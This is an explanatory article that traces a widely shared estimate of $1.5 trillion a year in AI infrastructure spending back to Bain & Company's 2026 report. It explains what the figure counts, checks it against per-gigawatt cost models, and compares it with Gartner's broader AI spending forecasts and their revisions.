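# The October 2026 estimate that AI spending is heading for $1.5 trillion a year: its source, what it counts and how it compares with AI revenue

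## Trace the figure to its source

Companies train and run artificial intelligence (AI) in data centers, which are warehouses of computer chips with the power supply, cooling and cabling that keep them working. On October 4, 2026, the news site TechRadar published Udinmwen's *Generate $6 trillion in annual revenue or face a major collapse* (2026), and shared links to the article carried the headline that AI spending "is racing toward $1.5T a year". The figure, an estimate of the cost of building data centers, circulated in the technology press that autumn.

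The figure comes from the management consultancy Bain & Company. In a September 29 report, Bain wrote that annual spending on AI infrastructure could reach $1.5 trillion by 2031. AI infrastructure means the buildings, power equipment, chips, memory and networking that AI runs on. The $1.5 trillion is an upper projection, and present spending is much lower. Bain expects the five largest builders to spend up to $780 billion in 2026 on everything they build.

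### Who builds, who rents and who sells

Bain's five builders are Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Meta and Oracle, which the industry calls hyperscalers. But the property consultancy Knight Frank, whose figures TechNode Global reported, counts only four companies, leaving out Oracle. In Business Journal Daily's *AI boom will drive data center capital expenditures to $1.7T by 2030*, an analyst at the research firm Dell'Oro lists other builders: AI developers, newer cloud companies that mostly rent out AI chips, and governments that want their own computing capacity.

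According to a Chinese summary of Bain's report, 金融界's *贝恩最新研究:AI基建狂潮须6万亿美元年收入托底* (2026), the leading AI data centers now approach one gigawatt of electrical power, roughly the output of a big nuclear reactor. Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio is one of them. Bain expects the largest campus to reach nine gigawatts by the end of 2030.

One company often builds a data center for another to use. The developer may pay for the land, the shell and the power connection, while the tenant installs the computers. Knight Frank expects AI-related sites to need $676 billion to $780 billion in development costs by 2030, with tenants spending at least as much again on equipment. A figure for "data center spending" that covers only developers therefore leaves out at least half the total.

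AI labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing from the hyperscalers. They sell chatbot subscriptions to the public and metered access to their models to businesses. Some companies have more than one role. Google, for example, builds data centers, rents them to other firms and sells its own AI.

### Capital expenditure, revenue, profit and annualized revenue

Stories about AI money mix up four accounting terms. To see how they differ, suppose a company spends $10 billion on a data center that will last five years. That $10 billion is capital expenditure, or capex, which is money spent on assets that last more than a year. In the first year, tenants pay the company $4 billion, which is its revenue, and it spends $1 billion on electricity and staff.

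Accountants spread the cost of the building over its useful life, charging $2 billion a year as depreciation, so the company's profit is not $4 billion minus $11 billion. It has made a profit of $1 billion before interest and tax, although it has $7 billion less in the bank than when it started. A company can therefore have capex above its revenue without making a loss, but a profit in one year does not mean that the building has paid for itself.

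Annualized revenue is the revenue from a recent month or quarter scaled up to a full year. If a company took in $500 million in December, its annualized revenue is $6 billion, even if it took in only $4 billion over the year. Fast-growing firms like to quote this number because it is larger. It remains accurate only if December's customers stay.

Bain's $1.5 trillion is capex in a single year. It measures neither what AI earns nor what the industry loses.

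### From the headline back to Bain

TechRadar gave its article three titles. The one on shared links gives the $1.5 trillion figure without a year, so someone who saw the story on social media couldn't tell from the title that the figure was for a future year, or how far off that year was. The Apple News title is about data center costs "doubling every 12 months". The web page's title includes a year, but for a different figure, with AI data centers said to "require $6 trillion by 2031".

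The article's tags name Bain, and the original source is a chapter of Bain's yearly technology report, Quinn's *New Innovation Is Required to Fund AI’s $6 Trillion Buildout* (2026). On the day of publication, Dina (2026) wrote in *AI needs $6tn a year by 2031*, a detailed account in The Next Web, that spending "could reach $1.5tn by 2031". Three days later, Cooter (2026) used the same verb and year in *$6T in annual AI revenue needed to pay off data center investments*, and the Chinese summary has an equivalent phrase. A photo caption in Bloomberg's story, which The National ran as *AI industry needs to earn $6 trillion by 2031* (2026), gives the figure as "as much as $1.5 trillion by 2031", which makes it a ceiling.

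Compared with these, "racing toward $1.5T a year" is not false, because spending can race toward a level it will reach in five years, if at all. But the newer wording omits "could" and the 2031 date. It also replaces "AI infrastructure" with "AI spending", which most readers would take to include software, salaries and electricity.

"Racing" describes recent growth better than the growth Bain projects. Bain estimates that the five hyperscalers' capex will have grown nearly fivefold in the three years to 2026, or about 70% a year. Going from $780 billion in 2026 to $1.5 trillion in 2031 would take growth of about 14% a year. The comparison is rough, because the smaller figure covers everything that five companies build and the larger one covers AI infrastructure worldwide, but it still points to much slower growth.

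The $6 trillion in the main argument of Bain's report is the yearly revenue that AI would need by 2031 to justify the spending, although the chapter title, "AI's $6 Trillion Buildout," makes it sound like a construction cost. It is also easy to confuse with Bain's projection, reported by Dina, that spending on new data center capacity will total $5 trillion to $6.5 trillion over the several years to 2030.

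### Who Bain is and what it sells

Bain sells advice to companies and investors, and its *Technology Report 2026* is partly research and partly marketing for that advice. The firm has published a technology report every autumn for seven years. David Crawford, who chairs its technology practice, wrote the introduction to the 2026 edition.

Bain & Company's main number changes from year to year, and so does what it measures. In 2024 it was the size of a market. Bain & Company's *Market for AI products and services could reach up to $990 billion* (2024) gave 2027 as the date. In 2025 it was the revenue needed to pay for the data centers of 2030. Bain & Company's *$2 trillion in new revenue needed to fund AI’s scaling trend* (2025) projected a shortfall of $800 billion a year. The chapter behind that announcement, Bain & Company's *How can we meet AI’s insatiable demand for compute power* (2025),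 put capital spending at about $500 billion a year. Twelve months later the spending figure had tripled to $1.5 trillion, while the target year had moved by one year. Even if a wider definition accounts for some of the rise, a projection that can change this much in a year deserves wide error bars. Elsewhere, Bain describes its data center forecast as scenario modeling and says the exact rate of growth "isn't certain".

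Bain has a commercial interest in AI. In April 2026 it told technology service firms to "bet big on AI", in Bain & Company's *Companies want AI, data, cloud, and security integration* (2026). In June it announced a partnership with Google Cloud to bring AI into large companies, according to MarketScale's *Bain & Company repositions the CIO as AI’s chief enabler*. Google is one of the five companies whose spending Bain adds up. Bain also advises technology investors. Lipman, Perry and Kieffer (2026), in *科技投资新时代开启*, a Chinese-hosted copy of a Bain paper, tell private equity firms how to buy software companies now that AI threatens them.

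Bain sometimes promotes its services alongside its research. When the 2026 report came out, Bain's head of AI in India told the news agency IANS that advantage would go to companies that quickly redesign their workflows and modernize their data systems (*AI boom needs $6 trillion annual revenue by 2031*, 2026). Bain sells help with both. The 2025 chapter on computing demand ends with the invitation "Ready to talk?"

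None of this shows whether the $1.5 trillion is too high or too low. A consultancy benefits from publicizing large numbers and urgent problems, and three weeks before the technology report Bain & Company had published both in *AI puts $4.7 trillion of profits at stake* (2026). But some of its clients must have disliked reading that their data centers depend on trillions in revenue that nobody has found. Josh Marshall, in Talking Points Memo's *Bain & Company Brainstorms Where The AI Revenue’s Gonna Come From*, remarked that Bain doesn't object to the boom but still comes close to saying "this is insane lol". Bain's commercial interest justifies looking for the assumptions behind the estimate, but not rejecting it.

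### How a year goes missing

The clearest case of a lost date is another figure in the same report, Bain's estimate of what existing kinds of AI product could earn. Dina gives it as $1.2 trillion to $1.8 trillion a year by 2031. The news agency copy in webindia123's *AI boom will need $6 trillion in annual revenue by 2031* (2026) says existing applications "could generate" the same sum, but gives no year. Open Magazine's *AI Needs $6 Trillion in Annual Revenue by 2031* keeps "could generate" in the article, but its summary for search engines refers to "today's $1.2–$1.8 trillion in AI revenue". All three appeared on September 29. The projection became a measurement within a day because someone dropped the year to save space and someone else then assumed the figure was current.

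Qualifiers also get dropped in retelling. According to Dina, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, found that the largest AI data centers double in size and cost about every 12 to 16 months. TechRadar's title for Apple News has the costs of AI data centers in general doubling every 12 months. Over five years, a cost grows 32-fold if it doubles every 12 months and about 13-fold if it doubles every 16. Both rates describe the largest single sites, so they are weak evidence of how fast the whole industry's spending grows.

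Even careful writers get the dates wrong when they summarize. Dina's opening sentence says the $6 trillion pays for data centers "being built today", but the calculation later in the same article starts from spending in 2031. Marshall also ties the requirement to "current levels" of capex. Cooter dates both figures accurately in no more space, giving $780 billion in 2026 for the hyperscalers and $1.5 trillion by 2031 for AI infrastructure.

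Some sources also mislabel Bain as Bain Capital, which is a separate investment firm. The web address of Marshall's post contains "bain-capital", and ServerNews' *К 2031 году ИИ-индустрия должна приносить $6 трлн ежегодно* (2026), a Russian retelling of an article in The Register about Bain's report, carries the tag "bain capital". A reader who relied on these labels would consider the motives of the wrong company.

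The $1.5 trillion figure has also been used to mean other things. Marshall uses it for AI revenue, apparently taking the midpoint of Bain's $1.2 trillion and $1.8 trillion. On October 15 TechRadar itself published Collins's *AI has a $2.5 trillion problem* (2026), whose summary puts the cost of AI infrastructure at $1.5 trillion "so far". That is a running total, whereas Bain's figure covers one future year.

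Readers can tell these uses apart by checking which year the figure belongs to, whose money it is, what the money buys, and whether someone measured the amount or projected it. With sums this large, it also helps to check whether the figure covers one year or many.

| Where the figure appears | Amount | Period | What it counts | Measured or projected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bain, as Dina reports it | $1.5 trillion | The year 2031 | Spending on AI infrastructure | Projected |
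| Udinmwen, headline on shared links | $1.5 trillion | A year, not stated which | "AI spending" | Not stated |
| Talking Points Memo | $1.5 trillion | The year 2031 | Revenue from AI products | Projected |
| Collins, summary | $1.5 trillion | All years up to October 2026 | Cost of AI infrastructure | Presented as already spent |
| Bain, as Cooter reports it | $780 billion | The year 2026 | Capex of the hyperscalers | Projected, for a year in progress |

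Other estimates of current spending support Bain's lower figure for 2026. Knight Frank expects Microsoft, Amazon's cloud division, Google and Meta to spend more than $650 billion in 2026, up from $376 billion in 2025. PwC's *Data centre outlook*, which uses a model by the forecasting firm Oxford Economics, puts data center spending across 46 countries and territories at roughly $800 billion. Dell'Oro expects worldwide data center spending to approach $1 trillion. The PwC and Dell'Oro totals include data centers that do no AI work, and they are still at least a third below $1.5 trillion.

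## Establish what the $1.5 trillion counts

金融界 gives the fullest list of what Bain's figure covers: new data centers, additional computing capacity, and continuing upgrades to existing GPUs, memory and networking equipment. GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the chips that do most of the calculation in AI. Business Standard's *Bain* (2026), a short agency report, and Dina and Kobie's *Here's how AI could pay for itself* (2026) give the same items in English.

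The list includes no software, services, salaries or electricity bills. The $1.5 trillion is capital expenditure, so it leaves out the cost of running a data center after it opens and what AI companies pay researchers to develop models. The research firm Gartner defines AI spending more broadly, so its totals need adjusting before they can be compared with Bain's.

Leaving out electricity makes fairly little difference to Bain's figure. In Epoch AI's cost model of a US data center with 1 GW of computing equipment, the site runs at 71% of its capacity on average, needs another 14% of power for cooling and other overheads, and pays 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour. It therefore uses about 7.1 billion kilowatt-hours a year, which cost roughly $590 million. That is 7% of the site's total yearly costs, which Epoch AI estimates at $8.5 billion, including a share of the purchase price. Even 150 such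 sites would pay only about $90 billion a year for power, or 6% of Bain's figure.

### Where the definition is unclear

Neither Dina nor Kobie says how much of the $1.5 trillion is for new capacity and how much is for upgrades. That split would help in comparing the figure with Bain's estimate from the year before, about $500 billion a year. A chart in Bain & Company's 2025 chapter shows the revenue needed "to fund the necessary data centers" and doesn't mention replacing old equipment. If the 2025 estimate left out upgrades, they account for some of the increase, but nobody outside Bain can tell how much.

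It is also unclear whether the estimate counts power plants. Bain's *AI Data Center Forecast* (2026), published in June, identifies access to power as the bottleneck for growth and describes operators who build their own generators on site, mostly gas-fired ones in the United States. In T&D World's *Forecasts Predict More Disciplined Growth Ahead for Data Centers*, Bain's Aaron Denman calls this the "go-to source". A gas plant is capital expenditure if the data center's owner builds it, but if a utility builds it, the owner pays through the electricity bill, which Bain leaves out. The list of components doesn't mention generation, although 金融界 includes power systems among the things that AI revenue will have to justify.

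Land isn't on the list either. It's also unclear whether the $1.5 trillion is in 2026 prices. At 3% inflation a year, $1.5 trillion in 2031 would be worth about $1.3 trillion in 2026 prices.

AI infrastructure is also hard to separate from ordinary cloud infrastructure. The hyperscalers run both kinds of service, sometimes in the same buildings, and their $780 billion in spending for 2026 includes both. Bain must have separated the two somehow to reach a figure for AI alone in 2031.

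### What one gigawatt costs

The industry measures data centers by either server power or facility power. Server power is the most the computing equipment can draw. Facility power also includes cooling and other overheads. It is typically about 1.3 times server power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), which describes a database that uses satellite images and permits to document large AI sites. A site with 1 gigawatt of facility power can therefore run only about 770 megawatts of servers.

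Epoch AI estimates the typical capital cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, but closer to $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power. Multiplying a site's facility power by $44 billion would therefore overstate its cost by almost half. Of the $44 billion, $30 billion buys computing hardware and $14 billion pays for the building, land, construction labor, and mechanical and electrical equipment.

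The brokerage Bernstein has a finer breakdown. The blog Techflie (2025) gives Bernstein's total as about $35 billion per gigawatt, with 39% going to GPUs. A blog is a weak source, but this total is close to the one implied by *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, an Investing.com article on the same research. In that article, chip foundries, which make chips to other firms' designs, receive 3% to 4% of the cost, or about $1 billion to $1.2 billion per gigawatt, which implies a total of $30 billion to $33 billion. The other shares in the table come from the same article, and the dollar amounts apply each share to $35 billion.

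| Component | Share of cost | Cost per GW |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 39% | $13.7 billion |
| Mechanical and electrical systems | Close to a third | $11 billion to $12 billion |
| Generators and turbines (within the third) | 6% | $2.1 billion |
| Transformers (within the third) | 5% | $1.8 billion |
| Backup power supplies (within the third) | 4% | $1.4 billion |
| Cooling | 4% | $1.4 billion |
| Storage | 1% to 1.5% | $0.4 billion to $0.5 billion |
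| Remainder, including networking, other server parts and the building | About a quarter | $8 billion to $9 billion |

The foundries' share isn't in the table because the price of the GPUs already includes it. Adding it would count the same dollars twice.

Bernstein's 39% for GPUs and Epoch AI's 68% for computing hardware are compatible because Epoch AI's category is broader and includes much of the remainder above. By either estimate, the building shell is a minor cost, and most spending on "data center construction" goes to electronics and the equipment to power them.

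### Why the split matters

A building can stay in use for decades, but chips wear out or fall behind newer models within years. Epoch AI accounts for this by multiplying each purchase price by a capital recovery factor, the fraction of the price the owner must earn back each year to recover the money, with a return, by the end of the asset's life. The factor is 0.24 for servers and networking and 0.13 for the facility.

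If a gigawatt of server power requires $30 billion of hardware and $14 billion of other costs, the hardware costs $7.2 billion a year and everything else $1.8 billion. Hardware is therefore 68% of the purchase price but 80% of the yearly cost of capital. These amounts are only illustrative, since Epoch AI's two estimates use different prices, but other plausible amounts would give a similar proportion.

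The result depends more on how long the computing equipment lasts, which is disputed, than on any assumption about the building. Epoch AI finds that a 1 GW site would cost about $13 billion a year, including running costs, if the equipment lasted three years and about $7 billion if it lasted seven.

Owners can also replace the chips and keep most of the rest of the site. Upgrading a whole site would cost around two-thirds of the original price by Epoch AI's figures, or somewhat more if the new chips need different cooling. Bernstein expects liquid cooling to become more common as chips pack more power into less space, so some air-cooled sites will need work before they can take new servers.

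A large part of the spending in 2031 could go toward the "upgrades" in Bain's list, which keep existing sites competitive. If servers last five years, those bought in 2026 would need replacing in 2031. If hardware makes up two-thirds of the $780 billion that the hyperscalers may spend in 2026, replacing it at the same price would cost about $500 billion, a third of Bain's $1.5 trillion. The real amount could be well below that, because some of the $780 billion has nothing to do with AI and owners may not replace every server. Spending on upgrades would continue even if the world stopped building data centers.

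### Check the figure against Bain's model

Bain also models data center construction, and its results allow a rough check. According to Dina, Bain projects $5 trillion to $6.5 trillion of spending by 2030 on nearly 150 GW of new capacity, which would almost triple the world's capacity in five years.

Dividing Bain's spending figures by 150 GW gives about $33 billion to $43 billion per gigawatt. That range falls between Epoch AI's figures of $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power and $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, so Bain's cost per gigawatt is reasonable whichever kind of power it counts.

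Spread over five years, Bain's range averages $1.0 trillion to $1.3 trillion a year. Since spending is rising, the later years should be above the average, so $1.5 trillion in 2031 fits. If spending grew at a steady rate from $780 billion in 2026 to $1.5 trillion in 2031, the total for 2026 to 2030 would be about $5.2 trillion, near the bottom of Bain's range. Reaching the top would take a higher starting point, which is likely, since companies other than the five hyperscalers also build data centers.

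The model covers new capacity, while the $1.5 trillion also includes upgrades. The model also probably includes ordinary data centers as well as AI ones. If adding 150 GW almost triples the world's capacity, the starting point was a little over 75 GW. Much of that must be ordinary data centers, since the property firm JLL's *2026 Global Data Center Outlook* attributes only about a quarter of data center workloads in 2025 to AI. Leaving out upgrades makes the model's total too low to compare directly with the $1.5 trillion, while including ordinary data centers makes it too high, and there is no way to know whether the two effects cancel out.

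More importantly, both projections come from Bain, so their agreement shows only that the firm's arithmetic is consistent. If 150 GW is too high, the $1.5 trillion probably is too. JLL expects only about 100 GW of new capacity between 2026 and 2030, and investment of up to $3 trillion. That is at most $30 billion per gigawatt, slightly below Bain's range. JLL's $1.2 trillion for real estate works out at $12 billion per gigawatt, close to the $14 billion that Epoch AI allows for everything except computing hardware. So the forecasters roughly agree on what a gigawatt costs, and disagree mainly about how much capacity the world will build. At Bain's cost per gigawatt, JLL's 100 GW would take $3.3 trillion to $4.3 trillion, so the difference in cost explains only $0.3 trillion to $1.3 trillion of the gap between the two totals. Bain's extra 50 GW accounts for the rest, about $1.7 trillion to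 $2.2 trillion.

Bain's 150 GW requires an average of 30 GW of new capacity a year. Bain says power is already the bottleneck, so the number of gigawatts looks like the less reliable half of the estimate.

### The doubling applies to the largest sites

Bain projects that the world's yearly spending on AI will rise from $780 billion in 2026 to $1.5 trillion in 2031, slightly less than one doubling in five years. On these figures, Udinmwen's headline about costs doubling every 12 months can't be describing the world's total spending. That total would reach $25 trillion in 2031 if it doubled every year, and more than $10 trillion if it doubled every 16 months.

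Epoch AI's rate of 12 to 16 months applies only to the largest sites. Kobie and The National's summary of the Bloomberg story both leave out this qualifier. Growth in the largest sites is a poor guide to growth in total spending, because one company can set a new size record with a single project. Total spending can also grow much more slowly than the largest sites if builders put more of their money into fewer, bigger sites.

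In November 2025, the 13 large US sites in Epoch AI's database held only about 15% of the world's AI computing power. Five of them were on course to pass 1 GW of facility power during 2026: Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle, xAI's Colossus 2, Microsoft's Fayetteville, Meta's Prometheus and OpenAI's Stargate Abilene. Epoch AI expected Microsoft's Fairwater to cost more than $100 billion once complete, the most of any site in the database, and to be fully operational by September 2027.

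Bain's examples are also single sites. Kobie reports that Prometheus had 600 MW in 2025 and cost about $24 billion, and that data centers of 1 GW to 2 GW now in development will cost $40 billion to $80 billion. 金融界 reports that Bain expects many sites to approach 2 GW by 2027. The 9 GW campus that Bain expects by the end of 2030 would cost $200 billion.

Going from 600 megawatts to 9 GW in about five years means doubling roughly every 15 months, in line with Epoch AI's rate. Going from $24 billion to $200 billion in the same time means doubling only about every 20 months. Cost grows more slowly than power because Bain's examples cost $40 billion per gigawatt today but only $22 billion per gigawatt in 2030, well below the $33 billion to $43 billion average in Bain's own model. At that average, a 9 GW campus would cost $300 billion to $390 billion. Bain may have taken the $200 billion from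 somewhere else, since IT Pro's *$200 billion to build a data center* gives the same figure in covering an earlier Epoch AI study of the largest AI computing systems.

Even at that price, the campus would account for only about 6% of the money in Bain's model. In its June forecast, Bain expected campuses of 1 GW or more to become standard for training the most advanced models, but thought the world would need fairly few of them. Inference, the work of answering users' requests once a model has been trained, can run in smaller data centers in many places.

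Computing capacity grows faster than power or cost, because newer chips do more calculation per watt and per dollar. In a June 2026 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, Ben Cottier found that the record for computing capacity in a single data center had doubled every seven months since August 2024.

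## Put other estimates on the same basis

Besides Bain's projection and Collins's running total, two Gartner forecasts come close to $1.5 trillion. About a year before Bain's report, Gartner (2025) forecast worldwide AI spending of nearly $1.5 trillion in 2025, counting software, services, phones and PCs as well as data center equipment. In November 2026, Gartner forecast spending of $1.563 trillion on AI infrastructure alone for 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Gartner Forecasts Global AI Spending Will Reach $4.05 Trillion in 2027*.

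| Source | Published | Amount | Scope | Yearly or cumulative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner | September 2025 | $1.479 trillion | All AI spending | Yearly, for 2025 |
| Bain, as The National reports it | September 2026 | Up to $1.5 trillion | AI infrastructure | Yearly, for 2031 |
| Collins | October 2026 | $1.5 trillion | AI infrastructure | Cumulative, to October 2026 |
| Gartner, as EconoTimes reports it | November 2026 | $1.563 trillion | AI infrastructure, including phones and PCs | Yearly, for 2026 |

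The amounts are close by coincidence. By Gartner's definition, AI spending had already passed $1.5 trillion a year in 2025, so the headline on Udinmwen's article was out of date when it appeared.

Collins's cumulative figure is plausible. At the end of July 2026, *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure* (Morales, 2026) estimated that 2026 would add $745 billion. If its $1 trillion total covers spending up to the end of 2025, adding three-quarters of $745 billion gives about $1.56 trillion by the start of October. If it already includes the first half of 2026, the October total is only about $1.2 trillion.

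### What Gartner counts as AI spending

Gartner published its latest forecast in November 2026. The amounts below come from IT之家's *Gartner预测：2027年全球人工智能支出将突破4万亿美元* (2026), a Chinese report that includes the whole table. Компьютерное Обозрение's *Gartner*, a Ukrainian report, gives the same figures. The shares are calculated from these amounts.

| Category | 2026 | 2027 | Share of 2026 total |
|---|---|---|---|
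| AI infrastructure | $1,563 billion | $2,397 billion | 57% |
| AI services | $576 billion | $746 billion | 21% |
| AI software | $458 billion | $649 billion | 17% |
| AI cybersecurity | $51 billion | $86 billion | 2% |
| AI agents and assistants | $30 billion | $67 billion | 1% |
| Generative AI models | $28 billion | $51 billion | 1% |
| Platforms for data science and machine learning | $26 billion | $35 billion | 1% |
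| Platforms for developing AI applications | $10 billion | $12 billion | Under 1% |
| AI data | $3 billion | $6 billion | Under 1% |
| Total | $2,746 billion | $4,050 billion | |

"AI services" means mostly consulting, in which vendors help a company plan its use of AI, prepare its data and connect the new systems to the old ones. "AI software" includes existing products to which the vendor has added AI features, so a company can become an AI customer just by renewing a license it has held for years.

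Both categories look generous. In July, in a separate forecast of all IT spending, Gartner (2026) put software at $1,468 billion for 2026 and services at $1,570 billion. By those totals, AI accounts for 31% of the world's software spending and 37% of its spending on IT services. Yet in May, Gartner's analyst John-David Lovelock said that enterprises "have yet to really flex their spending potential" on AI. Those shares are easier to reconcile with his remark if much of the money is ordinary IT spending on products that now include some AI.

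In its May forecast, Gartner (2026) counted devices as AI infrastructure, along with servers built for AI, the networks that connect them, AI chips and rented AI computing. In the September 2025 table, the devices were smartphones that can run generative AI and PCs with AI processors. At the time, Gartner expected buyers to spend $393 billion on the phones and $144 billion on the PCs in 2026. Together, those amounts equal more than a third of the $1.563 trillion it now gives for AI infrastructure.

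Gartner appears to count the full price of each AI phone and PC. Its 2025 figures for these add up to $389 billion, about half of the $790 billion it gives for all devices. Someone who replaced a phone that year probably added several hundred dollars to Gartner's AI spending total, even if they never used the phone's AI features.

Devices made up an even larger share of an earlier, narrower Gartner forecast. In March 2025, Gartner (2025) forecast $644 billion of spending on generative AI that year, including $398 billion on devices and only $65 billion on software and services combined.

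The July forecast puts 2026 spending on all data center systems, for AI and everything else, at $822 billion. Gartner's "AI infrastructure" figure is almost twice that, another sign of how broad the category is.

### How the forecasts changed

Gartner updates its AI spending forecast every few months, and each update has raised the total for 2026. It forecast $2.52 trillion in January (Gartner, 2026) and $2.59 trillion in May. In September it raised the total to $2.7 trillion (IANS, *Global AI spending to surge by 49.5 pc this year*, 2026).

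| Forecast published | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | $1,479 billion | $2,023 billion | – |
| January 2026 | $1,757 billion | $2,528 billion | $3,337 billion |
| May 2026 | $1,765 billion | $2,596 billion | $3,493 billion |
| September 2026 | About $1,810 billion, from the growth rate | About $2,700 billion | – |
| November 2026 | – | $2,746 billion | $4,050 billion |

Between January and November 2026, Gartner raised its estimate of total AI spending in 2026 by $218 billion, of which $197 billion was for infrastructure. It cut its estimate for services by about $13 billion. It also raised its total for 2027 by $713 billion, of which $649 billion was for infrastructure. So Gartner came to expect more spending by the companies building AI infrastructure, but hardly changed its forecast of spending by their customers.

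Servers account for much of the increase. In September 2025 Gartner expected $330 billion of spending on AI-optimized servers in 2026. By November 2026 it expected $528 billion, rising to $957 billion in 2027. Gartner attributes part of the growth in 2027 to "memflation", the rising price of the memory chips in each server, and *AI infrastructure spending to top $2 trillion next year* (Shepherd, 2026) also points to memory prices. Higher memory prices raise total spending without adding computing capacity.

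*AI spend soars to unprecedented levels* (Gibson, 2026) reports that Gartner also changed its categories in September 2026. Gartner moved agents and assistants that work across several business functions out of AI software into their own line, and added consumer assistants, which it hadn't counted before. The new line is only $30 billion in 2026, so the change had little effect on the total.

### Why the figure for 2025 rose

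Gartner's figure for 2025 kept rising too, even after the year had ended. Its original forecast was $1.48 trillion. It later announced a forecast of $2.52 trillion for 2026, with growth of 44%, which implies $1.75 trillion for 2025. The September 2026 forecast of $2.7 trillion, with growth of 49.5%, implies about $1.8 trillion.

Most of the rise came from one revision between September 2025 and January 2026, which added $279 billion to the estimate. Gartner made the September forecast with three and a half months of 2025 left. At the yearly rate it then expected, the world would have spent about $430 billion on AI in those months, so spending would have had to run about 65% above that rate to explain the whole revision.

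More likely, Gartner changed what it counts. In January it replaced the nine lines of its old table with eight new ones. Grouping the old lines to match the new ones shows roughly where the extra money came from.

| Group | 2025, as of September 2025 | 2025, as of January 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Services | $283 billion | $439 billion | +$157 billion |
| Servers, chips, rented computing, phones and PCs (later "AI infrastructure") | $884 billion | $965 billion | +$81 billion |
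| Software, platforms, cybersecurity and data | $298 billion | $338 billion | +$40 billion |
| Generative AI models | $14 billion | $14 billion | Under $1 billion |

Services account for more than half of the increase. Gartner had expected them to grow by only 9% in 2025, then raised its estimate of their size by 56% in four months. That looks like a new definition or method of measurement. The infrastructure estimate may have risen because Gartner's later list includes AI networks, which had no line in the old table. Cybersecurity also became a separate category, at $26 billion, although the old software lines may already have included some of it.

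Gartner didn't mention the revision in its January announcement, so the reason for it is an inference. The later rise, from $1,765 billion in May 2026 to about $1,810 billion in September, may be partly due to rounding. BTW Media's *Gartner sees AI investment nearing $1.5T this year* links to an article whose title gives the September total as $2.67 trillion, which would put 2025 at $1,786 billion.

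Growth rates are therefore reliable only when both figures come from the same forecast. Comparing the January 2026 forecast of $2.52 trillion with the September 2025 forecast of $1.48 trillion gives growth of 71% a year, but Gartner's own rate was 44%.

### How one dollar becomes $2.35

Broad totals can also count the same money more than once. Suppose a customer pays an AI lab $1.00 for a chatbot subscription. The lab spends 60 cents of it on computing rented from a cloud provider. The provider puts 45 cents toward a server, and the server's manufacturer pays 30 cents for the chip inside. (The amounts are invented.)

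Adding up the four sales gives $2.35, although the customer spent only $1.00. One way to avoid this double counting is to add up only what each company keeps after paying its supplier, which economists call value added. The lab keeps 40 cents, the cloud provider 15, the server maker 15 and the chipmaker 30, for a total of $1.00. Another way is to count only one link in the chain, such as what customers pay or what data center owners pay for equipment. Bain's figure is of this second kind because it measures capital expenditure, so it should include the chip once, in the price of the server.

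A cloud provider buys a server up front and rents it out for years, so during a building boom a year's spending on servers can be far larger than that year's revenue from the subscriptions that will eventually pay for them.

Gartner's total has lines for all four links: assistants and models, rented computing, servers, and chips. It is unclear whether the total removes the overlaps between them. The Next Platform's *Dicing, Slicing, And Augmenting Gartner’s AI Spending Forecast* (2025) quotes Lovelock as saying "This is a spending forecast, not a value-add projection". He added that the forecast represents both the money chip companies will make in a year and the money server companies will make.

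Taken literally, that means a chip sold to a server maker appears in both lines. The Next Platform instead inferred that the chip figure leaves out chips already inside the servers, because Gartner wouldn't add the lines together if they overlapped. Gartner doesn't disclose in its announcements whether it removes overlaps.

The September 2025 table limits how much double-counted chips could inflate the total. Chips were $209 billion of the $1,479 billion forecast for 2025. If all of them were also counted as part of servers, phones or PCs, removing the duplicates would lower the total by 14%, to about $1.27 trillion. Nobody outside Gartner can repeat the calculation for the later forecasts, because the published tables now combine all the hardware in one line, as The Next Platform's *Gartner Takes Another Stab At Forecasting AI Spending* points out.

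Rented computing matters much less. In a forecast for that market alone, Gartner (2026) expected customers to spend about $42 billion in 2026, with $23.3 billion going to inference and $19 billion to training. That is less than a tenth of what Gartner expects buyers to spend on AI servers.

### Convert Gartner's figure to Bain's definition

Gartner's $1.563 trillion for 2026 and Bain's $1.5 trillion for 2031 are both labelled "AI infrastructure", but Gartner's figure covers more. A rough conversion to Bain's definition shows that spending hasn't yet reached Bain's level. That definition doesn't include phones and PCs, rent, or chips already counted in servers. Without them, the only large item with a published amount is servers, at $528 billion. Networking equipment also belongs in the total, but Gartner doesn't publish a figure for it.

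Gartner's list also leaves out buildings and power equipment. Adding them at Epoch AI's ratio, $14 billion for every $30 billion of computing hardware, brings the total to about $770 billion, roughly half of Gartner's figure. That total is close to Bain's $780 billion for everything the hyperscalers build in 2026.

The same conversion for 2027 gives about $1.4 trillion. That is probably too high, because more expensive memory raises the cost of servers without requiring larger buildings. But the servers alone would cost $957 billion. If Gartner is right about 2027, spending could reach Bain's $1.5 trillion well before 2031.

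Citi's forecast is higher still. According to the Software Strategies Blog, the bank projects that worldwide AI-related capital expenditure by all kinds of spenders will rise from $1 trillion in 2026 to $3.8 trillion by 2030. Citi's definition is close to Bain's, but its 2030 figure is two and a half times Bain's and comes a year earlier. The two forecasts start from similar levels in 2026, and the same blog reports that Morgan Stanley also expects a little less than $1 trillion that year. Most of the difference is in the growth rate, about 40% a year for Citi and 14% for Bain.

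Other forecasts that seem comparable cover fewer kinds of spending. The research firm IDC counts only the servers and storage systems that run AI, so its totals leave out networking, power and buildings.

### What businesses spend on AI

Oxford Economics' *The AI share of enterprise tech budgets is set to rise sharply* (2026) puts global AI spending in 2025 at $340 billion, less than a fifth of Gartner's revised figure for the same year. The firm measures what companies spend on AI from their technology budgets, which was under 4% of those budgets in 2025. It expects this spending to reach around $3 trillion by 2035, or about 23% of the budgets.

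This measure leaves out consumer spending, and so most of the phones. It also can't include everything the hyperscalers build, because Knight Frank put the 2025 capital expenditure of just four of them at $376 billion, more than Oxford Economics' total for the whole world. It mostly counts what businesses pay for AI they intend to use: IT services, software, cloud computing and some hardware of their own. Finance, professional services, and IT and programming each spent more than $40 billion in 2025.

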